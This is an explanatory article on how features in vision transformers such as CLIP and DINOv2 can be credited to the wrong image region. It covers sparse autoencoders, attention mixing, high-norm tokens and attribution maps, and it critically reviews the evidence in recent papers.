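# Spurious feature attribution in vision transformers: when a feature is credited to the wrong part of an image

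## How features in a vision transformer are found and named

Spurious feature attribution is an error in interpreting neural networks that process images. These networks contain features, which are patterns of internal activity that appear for some images and not for others. Researchers give features names such as "dog's nose" or "sand" after looking at the images where the activity is strongest. The attribution is spurious when researchers credit a feature to a region or property of the image that appears alongside what activates the feature but does not activate it. For example, they may give the name "water" to a feature that responds to boats, because most photographs of boats contain water.

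It is easy to credit a feature to the wrong part of an image in vision transformers such as CLIP (trained on images paired with text) and DINOv2 (trained on images alone). These networks move information between parts of the image, so activity at one spot may depend on something on the far side of the picture. The error matters when people act on a feature's name. Someone who suppresses a "water" feature to see whether a classifier relies on water will draw the wrong conclusion if the feature responds to boats.

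### Patches, tokens and layers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, already dominant in language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Square patches of the image take the place of words. Cutting an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, or 196 in total.

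The network flattens the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix. The result is a token, a vector that represents the patch. Every later layer updates this vector. Tokens have 768 entries in the Base version of the model, 1,024 in Large and 1,280 in Huge. The network also adds a learned position vector to each token, since nothing else in the token records where the patch was in the image.

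The transformer also has a class token (CLS), which does not come from a patch and so has no location in the image. It starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, and it gathers information from the other tokens as it passes through the network. Its final state summarizes the whole image and is the input to a classifier.

All the tokens pass through a stack of layers: 12 in Base, 24 in Large, 32 in Huge. Each layer has two parts. In self-attention, every token takes in a weighted sum of information from all tokens. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token separately. If h stands for the tokens that enter the layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer computes

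h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer in a vision transformer adds its output to a token's current value instead of replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. They wrote about language models, but vision transformers have the same additive structure. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

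A patch token keeps its place in the grid through every layer, but its content does not stay local. By the eleventh layer, it still carries some information from its own patch, along with information that eleven rounds of self-attention have brought in from other tokens. Software can always map the token back onto its original square, but that square may not explain what the token now contains, which is where most of the problems in this subject begin.

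### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

The simplest units to study inside a network are its neurons, the individual numbers that make up its internal vectors. Many neurons don't fit any single description. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives the example of a neuron in a classic vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes one hypothesis about the cause, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the vector space instead of its own neuron. If this is right, reading one neuron at a time mixes several features, and directions are the natural units to study.

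A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and vision researchers then took over the method. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use essentially the following form. The SAE takes in a single token h and computes

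z = ReLU(W_e(h − b))

Here b is a learned offset and W_e a learned matrix with one row for each feature, usually many times more rows than h has entries. Each row acts as a detector: the SAE multiplies it with the token, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The number z_k is then the activation of feature k at that token. A second matrix, W_d, rebuilds the token from the active features:

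ĥ = W_d z + b

Column k of W_d is the direction of feature k, so the rebuilt token is a sum of directions, each scaled by its activation. (Published versions differ in how they place the offsets.) Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, so a larger λ yields fewer active features per token and a less accurate reconstruction.

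The SAE is trained without human labels, and its loss has no term for meaning, so the finished dictionary is a list of numbered directions. Its input is the activation h of one token at a time, not the pixels, and h already includes whatever that token has absorbed from the rest of the image. When a feature fires at a token, the SAE therefore doesn't show which patches the responsible content came from.

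It is also unclear how well SAEs solve the problem of polysemantic features, which they were meant to solve. In *Prisma*, a paper on an open toolkit for this kind of research, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) counted roughly 500 or more active features per patch in SAEs for a CLIP model, compared with 12 to 74 per token in SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small. When they capped the number at 64 or 128, they still found polysemantic features. They offer several explanations, including that images carry denser information than text and that each of CLIP's 50 or so patches has to hold more information than each of GPT-2's 1,024 tokens, but they leave the question open.

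Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained sparse autoencoders of three designs on three image models and three datasets. All 27 combinations reconstructed the tokens well, accounting for 89 to 99 percent of the variance. But the features scored low on tests of whether they have one coherent meaning, and the two measures designed to test this did not correlate with each other. Low reconstruction loss is therefore poor evidence that a feature has one meaning that can be named. Most work in the field assumes, more hopefully, that many features do.

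### The naming routine

With variations, researchers name a feature as follows:

1. They run a large collection of images through the model and the SAE, and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. They reduce the activations in each image to one score, for instance the average over all patches, and keep the few images that score highest.
3. They lay the activation map over each of these images, so that patches where the feature fires strongly appear bright and the others dark.
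4. They look for what the bright patches have in common.
5. They write that down as the feature's label.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder for CLIP. The CLIP image model they use is a Base transformer with 16-pixel patches and twelve layers. PatchSAE expands each 768-entry token from the eleventh layer into 49,152 features, so an image yields 197 activations for every feature, 196 for the patches and one for the class token. Lim and colleagues select reference images by average activation, then multiply each patch of the picture by the feature's activation there, so that patches with high activation remain visible and the rest fade out. With this method they find features for yellow flowers, for hens (in two photographs with quite different styles and backgrounds)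 and for the printed word MILK.

Lim and colleagues call the resulting map the "spatial attribution" of a concept and write that it "highlights the contributing patches for the concepts". The map shows where the activation is, but it does not measure whether the bright patches contributed to that activation.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, start with patches that a user marks in an image, such as those covering a blue jay's wing. The software encodes each patch with the SAE, adds up each feature's activations across the patches, selects the features with the largest totals, and retrieves the images that activate those features most. From these images, they identify a CLIP feature they name "Brazil", which fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana,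 and another that fires on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes.

The routine can catch mistakes. Stevens and colleagues also looked for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2 and found a candidate that activated on their Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps, so they rejected that interpretation. They also checked that CLIP's "Brazil" feature does not activate on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Such checks show which images a feature responds to. They show much less about which part of an image is responsible, and they cannot distinguish the true cause from something that appears alongside it in every top image.

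Automated labelling follows the same logic. Chiaburu and colleagues take the ten images with the highest average activation for a feature, cut each into a 4 by 4 grid, and have a captioning model describe every square. A language model receives the captions and activation strengths for five of the images and proposes a concept. It then receives captions from the other five and from five random images, and uses the concept to predict how strongly the feature activates in each square. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In a small survey, this score correlated with that of human participants (r = 0.62), but with only 14 images, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

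Because labels are scored square by square, a label does well when it describes the places where the feature fires. A correct label would tend to do badly if it described evidence elsewhere in the image. The monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this by comparing whole images. A feature scores highly if the images that strongly activate it resemble one another. However, this doesn't show which part of the images the feature responds to, since photographs of boats on water resemble one another whether the feature responds to the boats or to the water.

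These methods assume that a feature fires where its evidence is, though papers seldom state this. *D-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to transformers that generate images, comes close to making it a definition. For each feature, it finds the most active token in every image, keeps the strongest patches across images, and treats these patches as the feature's "visual evidence". Han and colleagues object that the existing naming methods all presuppose localised features. The same group, in Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, adds that when a feature's activity is scattered, ranking patches by activation supports only the correlational claim that the feature tends to appear in images like these. The class token does not correspond to any patch, so its features have no active patches to rank.

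The assumption that a feature's evidence lies where the feature is active has some basis. In convolutional networks, the older design for image models, each layer gathers information from a neighbourhood that grows only gradually, so activity and evidence usually lie close together. In a transformer, too, each patch token starts out from its own patch. Han and colleagues accept that the routine works well for localised features, which were most of the features they saw. But the activation map looks much the same for other features, so it is hard to tell from the map which kind a feature is.

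### Three questions about one photograph

Suppose an SAE feature is active on a photograph of a white cup of coffee on a checked tablecloth. We can ask three questions about the feature, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The activation map shows directly where the feature fires. For example, the brightest tokens might lie on the cloth, a little to the left of the cup.

Finding out what makes a feature activate requires changing the image. Suppose a feature activates on a checked cloth in an image that also contains a cup. If covering the cup makes the activation on the cloth collapse, but replacing the checked cloth with a plain one does not, the feature is responding to the cup. The original activation map can't show this, because it would look the same whichever way the test came out.

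To test whether a model uses a feature, one has to change the feature while leaving the image alone. A feature that is active when CLIP matches a photograph to the caption "a cup of coffee" may not have helped to produce that match. Stevens and colleagues reduced a feature they had named "blue feathers" in a model classifying a picture of a blue jay, and the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is good evidence that the classification depended on the feature, but it does not establish which pixels had activated it. Lim and colleagues' tests of removing features from CLIP leave the same question open.

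Where a feature fires, what makes it fire, and what it affects are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. For example, a feature can fire on the cloth because of the cup and have no effect on the caption, or it can fire on the cup because of the cup and determine the match.

Spurious attribution is a wrong answer to the second question, and the error can be about a region or a property. In the photograph above, a researcher who follows the bright patches will label the feature "checked cloth", which gets the region wrong. Suppose instead that the brightest tokens lie on the cup, and that every top image shows coffee in a round white cup. The activation may come from the pale rim rather than the coffee, in which case an empty bowl would activate the feature just as well. The label "coffee" would then be wrong even though the map shows the right region. More top images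 of the same sort would not help tell the two apart, because coffee and rim appear together in all of them.

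## How self-attention moves information between patches

Self-attention is the only part of a vision transformer that can move information between tokens. A feature can therefore fire on a tablecloth because of a cup only if self-attention carries information about the cup to the tablecloth's tokens.

### The update for one token

A self-attention layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: the token's query, key and value. To update token i, the layer compares the query of i with the key of every token j and converts the results into weights:

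a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. The weights are positive and sum to 1. In the field's vocabulary, token i attends to token j with weight a_ij. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the values to the old token:

h′_i = h_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j

The sum covers all tokens, including i itself and the class token. Each v_j is a value vector after a further matrix has mapped it back to the size of a token. Real layers run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and add up the results. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of each head as a convex mixture, meaning a weighted average of value vectors.

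Now suppose an SAE reads the token at this point, leaving out the MLP. Let w be the row of the SAE's encoder that detects one feature, and θ the threshold that the SAE's offset sets for it. The feature's activation at token i is

z(i) = ReLU(w·h_i + Σ_j a_ij (w·v_j) − θ)

Any token j can push the sum over the threshold if a_ij and w·v_j are large enough, and the formula has no term for the distance between i and j. A token can also lower the activation even when its w·v_j is zero. The attention weights sum to 1, so the more closely its key matches the query of i, the less weight the other tokens get.

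The dependence compounds over layers. Write A₁ and A₂ for the tables of attention weights in two successive layers, and ignore the MLPs and the value matrices. After both layers the tokens are

(I + A₂)(I + A₁)h = h + A₁h + A₂h + A₂A₁h

The last term describes content that travels from patch j to some token m in the first layer and from m to i in the second. Token i can therefore hold content from patch j even if it gives j almost no weight in either layer. Each further layer doubles the number of terms, so eleven layers give 2,048. Only the original h involves no attention.

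In practice, this is more complicated because the MLPs transform these mixtures in ways that do not separate cleanly into contributions. Kim and colleagues express the general idea as a recursion in which the image region that contributes to a token is a weighted combination of the regions that contribute to the tokens one layer down. At the input, each patch's region is just the patch itself.

### Pills, a face and a floor

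As a simplified example, a photograph of pills scattered on a floor next to a frowning person can be reduced to three tokens, one each for the pills, the face and the floor. Along the direction of some feature, the pills' value vector measures 4, the face's 3 and the floor's 0. The feature fires when the attention-weighted sum of these values exceeds a threshold of 1, and its activation is the excess.

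| Token | Weight on pills (4) | Weight on face (3) | Weight on floor (0) | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Face | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Pills | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |

The floor token attends mostly to the pills and the face, so its weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.2. The pill token attends mostly to the floor and stays below the threshold. The activation map is bright on the floor, almost dark on the face and black on the pills. Anyone who labeled the feature by its brightest patch would name it after the floor, although the floor's own contribution along the feature's direction is zero.

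The floor still has some influence, however, because its query helped set the attention weights. A different floor might change the activation by making its token attend to different patches.

The example has only one head, which makes little difference to the argument. It also has no residual term, so it leaves out the old token h_i, and this can matter a great deal. If this layer is the first to write anything along the feature's direction, the old tokens contribute zero and the numbers in the table don't change. If the old tokens already measured 4, 3 and 0 along that direction, adding them back gives activations of 3.7 on the pills, 3.1 on the face and 2.2 on the floor. The floor still activates without any evidence of its own, but the patch with the highest activation is now the right one. How misleading an activation map is therefore depends on how much of their own content real tokens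 keep.

### High-norm tokens

Some patch tokens keep very little information about their own patch. DINOv2's attention maps have bright spots on plain background that the earlier DINO model's maps do not. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traces these spots to tokens whose vectors are roughly ten times as long as the rest at the model's output, called high-norm or outlier tokens. In a 40-layer DINOv2 model, 2.37 percent of all tokens had vectors longer than the paper's cutoff of 150.

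The high-norm tokens separated from the others at around layer 15. They emerged only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, often in uniform background. Darcet and colleagues also found them, even at the Base size, in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, which learns from class labels.

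To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear models that predict one kind of information from a single token. Some probes predicted local information (the patch's position and pixel values), and others predicted the class of the whole image.

| What the probe reads from one DINOv2 token | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
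| Exact position in the grid (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixels of its own patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft model (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car model (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

High-norm tokens had lost much of their local information and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn to recognise patches with redundant content and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. A probe can only show that information is recoverable, so these results alone do not establish that the model uses it.

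A single ordinary token, chosen at random, was enough to identify which of a thousand ImageNet classes an image belonged to in about two thirds of cases. Some of those tokens lay on the object itself, but the rest probably could not have done so well without content from other patches. The gap between the two kinds of token was only about three points on ImageNet, but it was much larger on tasks that require fine distinctions, such as telling car models apart.

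To fix this, Darcet and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to store this information. They added a few extra tokens to the input, called register tokens, and discarded them at the output. These tokens have learned starting values and don't correspond to any part of the image. When they trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible spots. On a standard dataset, a method that finds objects by comparing patch tokens improved from 35.3 to 55.4 percent correct with DINOv2, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent.

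Researchers have since used registers for other purposes. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), for instance, uses them to exchange global information across several images. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 features on a DINOv2 model with four registers. Some of the features were specific to the registers and captured properties of the whole scene, such as illumination and motion blur.

A register may not simply take over the role of a high-norm token. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that features of register tokens matched high-level visual concepts, while features of high-norm patch tokens were more often about structure and texture. This is evidence against treating the two as interchangeable stores of global meaning.

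A clean map also doesn't guarantee that the image-level output depends on the patches the map highlights. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token in a model with registers attends to the registers as well as the patches. The class token's image-wide information may therefore come from tokens that have no location in the image.

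*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) traces such artifacts to a broader behavior called lazy aggregation, in which the model uses irrelevant background patches as a shortcut to represent the whole image. The paper attributes this behavior to combining global attention with training signals that describe only the image as a whole. If this is right, removing the few tokens with extreme norms fixes only part of the problem.

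Comparing studies also requires care because they define high-norm tokens differently. Darcet and colleagues picked their cutoff by eye from a distribution with two clear peaks. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead takes the top 2 percent of norms in each model, so some tokens are always classified as outliers, even in a model with no second peak.

### Moving high-norm tokens by hand

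Probes did not show what makes a token high-norm or whether its location matters. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) answered both questions in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by intervening inside the network. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through a Base-size OpenCLIP model and recorded the largest token norm after each attention step and MLP. The high norms appeared after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the high-norm tokens, and these neurons were active at every high-norm position in an image, not just the one with the highest norm.

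Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons. To find them automatically, they averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions, in the layers up to where the high norms emerge, and kept the neurons with the highest averages. They kept ten in OpenCLIP and 45 in a Large DINOv2 model, where the high norms appear at layer 17.

The intervention copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a chosen patch and set the neuron's activation everywhere else to zero. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's strong attention. The intervention could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. Applying it to an equal number of random neurons did not move the high norms, even when the random neurons were given the register neurons' high activations. This is good evidence that register neurons help determine where high-norm tokens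 appear.

Jiang and colleagues then moved the activations out of the image patches and into one added token, initialized to zeros. OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet pictures to class names stayed at 71.3 percent in the Base model and 76.4 percent in the Large one. In DINOv2, a probe on the added token identified the ImageNet class 84.5 percent of the time, the same rate as a probe on the original high-norm tokens. When they deleted the activations instead of moving them, OpenCLIP's accuracy dropped by about 20 percent.

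So the model depends on these activations, but they don't have to be at any particular patch. If a feature fires on a high-norm token, the bright patch in its activation map is weak evidence of what the feature responds to. At most, it suggests that the patch was plain enough for its token to be reused. Even the location is unstable. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) found that shifting an image's crop by one patch was enough to move CLIP's high-norm tokens.

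The location of the high-norm tokens does affect which local content the model loses. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes the model misidentify it. These attacks succeeded on 50.5 percent of about 1,000 photographs. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches that contained the writing, the rate fell to 7.5 percent, practically the same as the 7.6 percent they got by painting over the text. They conclude that the patch's own content is lost at these tokens rather than transferred elsewhere.

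The role of high-norm tokens may be partly unrelated to the content of the image. When Jiang and colleagues spread the activations over five added tokens instead of one, the information the other tokens received from them hardly changed (a cosine similarity of 0.985, where 1 means the same direction). They take this as support for earlier work that treats such tokens as a bias, a roughly constant term that attention needs to function. The probes show that the tokens also hold image-wide information, so both accounts may be partly right.

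These findings concern about 2 percent of tokens in two families of models. They show that a token in a vision transformer can stop representing the patch at its location, but not that the remaining tokens do so.

### What stays local

Most patch tokens probably still describe their own surroundings, partly because the residual stream keeps a token's local content unless a later layer removes it. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared what each layer receives with what it passes on. It found that patch tokens changed mostly in the early layers and little in the later ones, while the class token changed little at first and rapidly later. In the probes by Darcet and colleagues, a linear model could still predict an ordinary token's position to within about one patch, on average, after 40 layers.

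Segmentation is a more practical test. The task is to label every pixel with its category, and the usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures how well predicted and true regions overlap. Using only a linear classifier on DINOv2's frozen patch tokens, Darcet and colleagues reached 46.6 mIoU on ADE20k, a dataset of everyday scenes, and 47.9 when the model had registers. These scores would not be possible if every patch token contained only the same summary of the image.

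Ro and colleagues studied the same question feature by feature. They divided the features of a CLIP SAE into those whose activation maps stay in place when the crop shifts and those whose maps move. In a Base model, 17,329 of 24,576 features were stable. Removing the stable features from the patch tokens cut the segmentation score from 25.87 to 11.65, while removing the others barely changed it (26.02). The stable group is more than twice as large, so some of the drop may reflect how many features were removed. Still, the pattern held in two larger CLIP models, which suggests that local features are the majority and carry most of the spatial detail.

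Segmentation results show that a token contains information about what is at its location, but not that the information came from there. For example, a token on a patch of blue might be labelled "sky" partly because of the rooftops below it. Spurious attribution concerns where the information came from, so a model can segment well and still have features that activate on patches away from the evidence for them.

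### How depth and training change locality

A common measure of mixing is attention distance, the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. It leaves out the size of the value vectors, though a large weight on a value vector close to zero moves hardly any information. It also leaves out the residual term. These omissions make it useful mainly for comparing layers or models.

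Attention widens steadily with depth in some vision transformers but not in others. In *Growing to See* (2026), a self-supervised baseline had its shortest attention distances at around layer 11 and attended more widely after that. Two models that grew during training had their most local attention much earlier, at layers 3 to 6. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) compared two training protocols on small image datasets. On one dataset, the modern protocol produced a head in the first layer with an average distance of about 0.008, which means each patch attended almost exclusively to itself or its nearest neighbours. Under the older protocol, no head in any layer had an average distance below about 0.31. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found a steady increase in CLIP, with local attention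 in the lower layers and mostly global attention at the top.

The final layer may be a special case. According to *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), patch tokens in an ImageNet classifier stay local until the last layer, which mixes them thoroughly. After that layer, a classifier trained only on the class token still identified the image correctly 75.75 percent of the time, on average, when given a single patch token instead. SAE activation maps from the last layer of such a model should therefore be much less meaningful than those from the layer before it.

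The training objective seems to matter at least as much as depth. When *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) used attention maps to outline objects without further training, DINOv2 did better than CLIP and DeiT-III, whose maps contained substantial artifacts.

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested patch tokens in dozens of models by treating each one as if it were the class token and scoring how strongly it indicated the correct class. For every image, they then compared the average score on the object with the average score on the background. The object scored higher in over 90 percent of images for most classifiers, but in only 2 to 4 percent for three of OpenAI's CLIP models. For DINOv2, the figure varied between 41 and 98 percent, depending on model size and whether the model had registers.

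CLIP's result undermines the assumption that a patch which scores high for "cat" must show a cat. It does not mean that the tokens have lost their location. If the background scores higher than the object in 98 percent of images, the tokens clearly distinguish the two, but with the sign reversed. The result is also limited by the method, which applies an output stage that training had usually fitted to the class token alone, and which reads out whole classes rather than SAE features.

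Good performance doesn't prevent this problem. Two sizes of the DeiT classifier, both accurate, came out at 92.2 and 1.4 percent. Schaffer and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial images and found that runs that differed only in their random starting point could produce opposite results.

They proved a related result for a toy transformer with a single attention layer and a residual connection. Its value matrix is a multiple of the identity, with the scale set by α. For every α above 0 and every α of −1 or less, the class token gives the same optimal answers. Yet on average the object's token scores above the background when α is positive and below it when α is −1 or less. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore doesn't favor either range of α. The toy model shows that both outcomes are possible, but not which one a real model will reach.

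The measurement closest to the naming routine comes from Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They fed patch tokens from three image models into a language model, through a learned linear map, and read them with an SAE whose features already had text labels. For each image they took the three most active features and kept those whose labels named an object in the picture. They checked whether each feature's most active token lay inside the box human annotators had drawn around that object. The token was inside the box in 92.7 percent of cases for DINOv2, 70.2 percent for I-JEPA (which learns by predicting missing parts of an image) and 20.1 percent for CLIP.

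Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to training. CLIP learns to match a whole image to a caption, which does little to encourage keeping details in their place, whereas DINOv2's objective also rewards local content. But the figures describe the image model and the language model together, and CLIP's score improved noticeably with a larger language model. A hit is also easy to get when the box fills most of the picture, and it doesn't prove that the object in the box caused the activation. Still, the brightest patch is a much better guide to a feature's evidence in DINOv2 than in CLIP, the model researchers have used the naming routine on most.

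## Features that fire away from their evidence

Unlike Kravets and colleagues, Han and colleagues compared where a feature fires with an estimate of where its evidence lies. The usual activation map shows where the feature fires. To estimate where the evidence lies, they used an attribution map, which they call the feature's effective receptive field. It traces the feature's activation at one token back through the network to estimate how much each image patch contributed. A feature is non-localized if its most active tokens lie away from the patches this second map highlights.

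They studied a Large CLIP model with 14-pixel patches and trained one Matryoshka SAE per layer, each on 500 million patches from ImageNet. A Matryoshka SAE learns several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest set of features has to reconstruct the token on its own, a larger set that includes those features has to reconstruct it better, and so on. Most features fit the assumption behind the naming routine. At layer 22, for example, features for human faces and for frowning faces both fired on the faces.

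### Five features from CLIP

The main exception they describe is a feature named "Despair". In one photograph, its most active token lies on the floor in the background, while the attribution map highlights spilled pills elsewhere. In the follow-up paper, Kim and colleagues show the four images that activate this feature most. Its activation is spread over several distant regions, and the most active token can fall on a spot with no obvious connection to the name. Someone looking at the whole images might have thought of pills anyway, so the map mainly helps to choose among the things these images have in common.

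The "roaring face" feature involves a smaller error that is easier to miss. According to Han and colleagues, the feature requires eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, though the obvious label is just "open mouth". The routine finds the right animal but the wrong part of it, because nearly every photograph of an open mouth also contains eyes and a nose.

Feature 14 of layer 22, "Three", has its most active tokens in seemingly arbitrary places. The attribution maps that Kim and colleagues show for it highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. They conclude that the feature represents the number three. The digit is the best evidence for this, because a feature for small groups of things would have no reason to respond to it. CLIP also learns from captions, where the word "three" could connect a printed digit with a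 group of dogs. The images of three objects are weaker evidence, because the attribution map of a feature for groups would highlight all three objects too. Kim and colleagues don't report testing whether the activation falls when one of the dogs is painted out or a fourth animal is added, which would be needed to show that the number matters.

"Knight Armor", feature 69 of layer 20, is a milder case. Its most active patches come from scenes with armored knights, so it is unclear which part of the scene activates it. The attribution map concentrates on the metallic texture and structure of the armor, which counts against labels such as "castle" or "horse". The map doesn't show whether other polished metal, such as a kettle, would activate the feature just as well.

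The last example, "Green Image", is a feature of the class token, so it has no activation map. Its attribution map highlights green regions across the whole scene. Someone looking only at the top images would probably have chosen the same name, but the map also shows that the activation comes from the green areas rather than something else these images share. However, large green areas in photographs are mostly plants, so only recoloring the leaves would show whether the feature responds to the color or the vegetation.

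Han and colleagues write that the patches in such a map "causally drive" the activation. In their follow-up, they call the patches "attributional evidence" and say they do not claim formal causal identification. The later wording is more accurate because their preferred attribution method computes its scores from the unaltered image. A high score is therefore a prediction that changing the patch would change the activation, which still has to be tested by changing the patch.

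### Pills, a frown, or both

Han and colleagues also claim that "Despair" fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. This is much stronger than claiming that the pills matter, because it implies that neither pills without a frown nor a frown without pills would activate the feature. An attribution map of a photograph that contains both cannot test either case.

The simplified example from the previous section shows why. There, the floor token received 2.0 from the pills and 1.2 from the face, and the feature fired when the sum exceeded a threshold of 1. Suppose covering an object removes only its contribution. The table shows the feature's activation on the floor at that threshold and two higher ones.

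| Threshold | Pills and face | Pills only | Face only | What the feature needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Either one |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 | The pills (the face adds strength) |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | Both |

A method that divides the activation in proportion to the contributions would assign 62.5 percent to the pills and 37.5 percent to the face in every row, so the map would look the same whether the feature needed both objects or only one. A real network is even less predictable, because covering the pills also changes the attention weights.

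The evidence for the claim consists of attribution maps. Han and colleagues do not report what happens to "Despair" when they remove the pills or the face. They run insertion tests, which restore patches to a blank image in order of their scores, but report averages over many features and images. In the follow-up, Kim and colleagues say the spilled pills drive the feature and don't repeat the claim about the frown.

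This claim would be easy to check, because photographs of spilled pills without people and of frowning people without pills are both common. If the feature did not fire on either kind but fired when someone edited the two into one image, the claim would be well supported. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports only the weaker reading that the pills probably contribute to an activation that peaks on the floor. The evidence supports the name "Despair" even less, since "overdose" or "medication" would also describe the photograph.

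### How common such features are

Han and colleagues estimated how common non-localized features are by checking the first 100 features of each layer by hand. They marked a feature as non-localized if its most active patches did not match its attribution map. They found few before layer 9, all of them features of the class token. The share rose sharply in the later layers and peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22.

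A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty. If the features were a random sample, the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, would give

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.14, n = 100 and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, this is 0.153 ± 0.068, so the peak could be from roughly 9 to 22 percent of features.

The result for the early layers is statistically firmer. A class-token feature counts as non-localized even if the network barely mixes its patches. Excluding these features, Han and colleagues found no cases among roughly 800. For a random sample of that size, the same formula puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.5 percent. (The follow-up says that early cases are "largely" class-token features, so there may have been an exception or two.) Sampling error therefore can't explain the difference between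 early and late layers. Han and colleagues don't say how many of the 14 cases at layer 22 were class-token features, so the share of patch features that fire in the wrong place may be lower than 14 percent.

But the first 100 features are not a random sample. The numbering is arbitrary in an ordinary SAE, but in a Matryoshka SAE the first features have to reconstruct the token on their own, which favors broad features that are useful for many images. Broad features could be more or less prone to firing away from their evidence than specialized ones, so the direction of the bias is unknown. "Three" and "Knight Armor" have numbers below 100, but "Despair" is number 6,824, and another scattered feature, "Yawning animal", is number 10,303. The hundred features that Han and colleagues inspected are therefore less than 1 percent of the dictionary.

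Judging mismatches adds further uncertainty because it is subjective, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Someone had to decide how far apart two blurry regions must be to count as a mismatch. That decision also depends on the attribution map. If the attribution method makes more errors in deep layers, where it has to work back through more of the network, it will produce extra mismatches there, and part of the rise in mismatches with depth could be an artifact.

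All the counts come from one CLIP model. Ro and colleagues found higher figures in CLIP for shifting activation maps, as did Kravets and colleagues for bright tokens outside the object. Neither study compared activation with evidence, so these figures don't contradict the 14 percent, but they make it unwise to treat 14 percent as the rate for CLIP, let alone for vision transformers in general.

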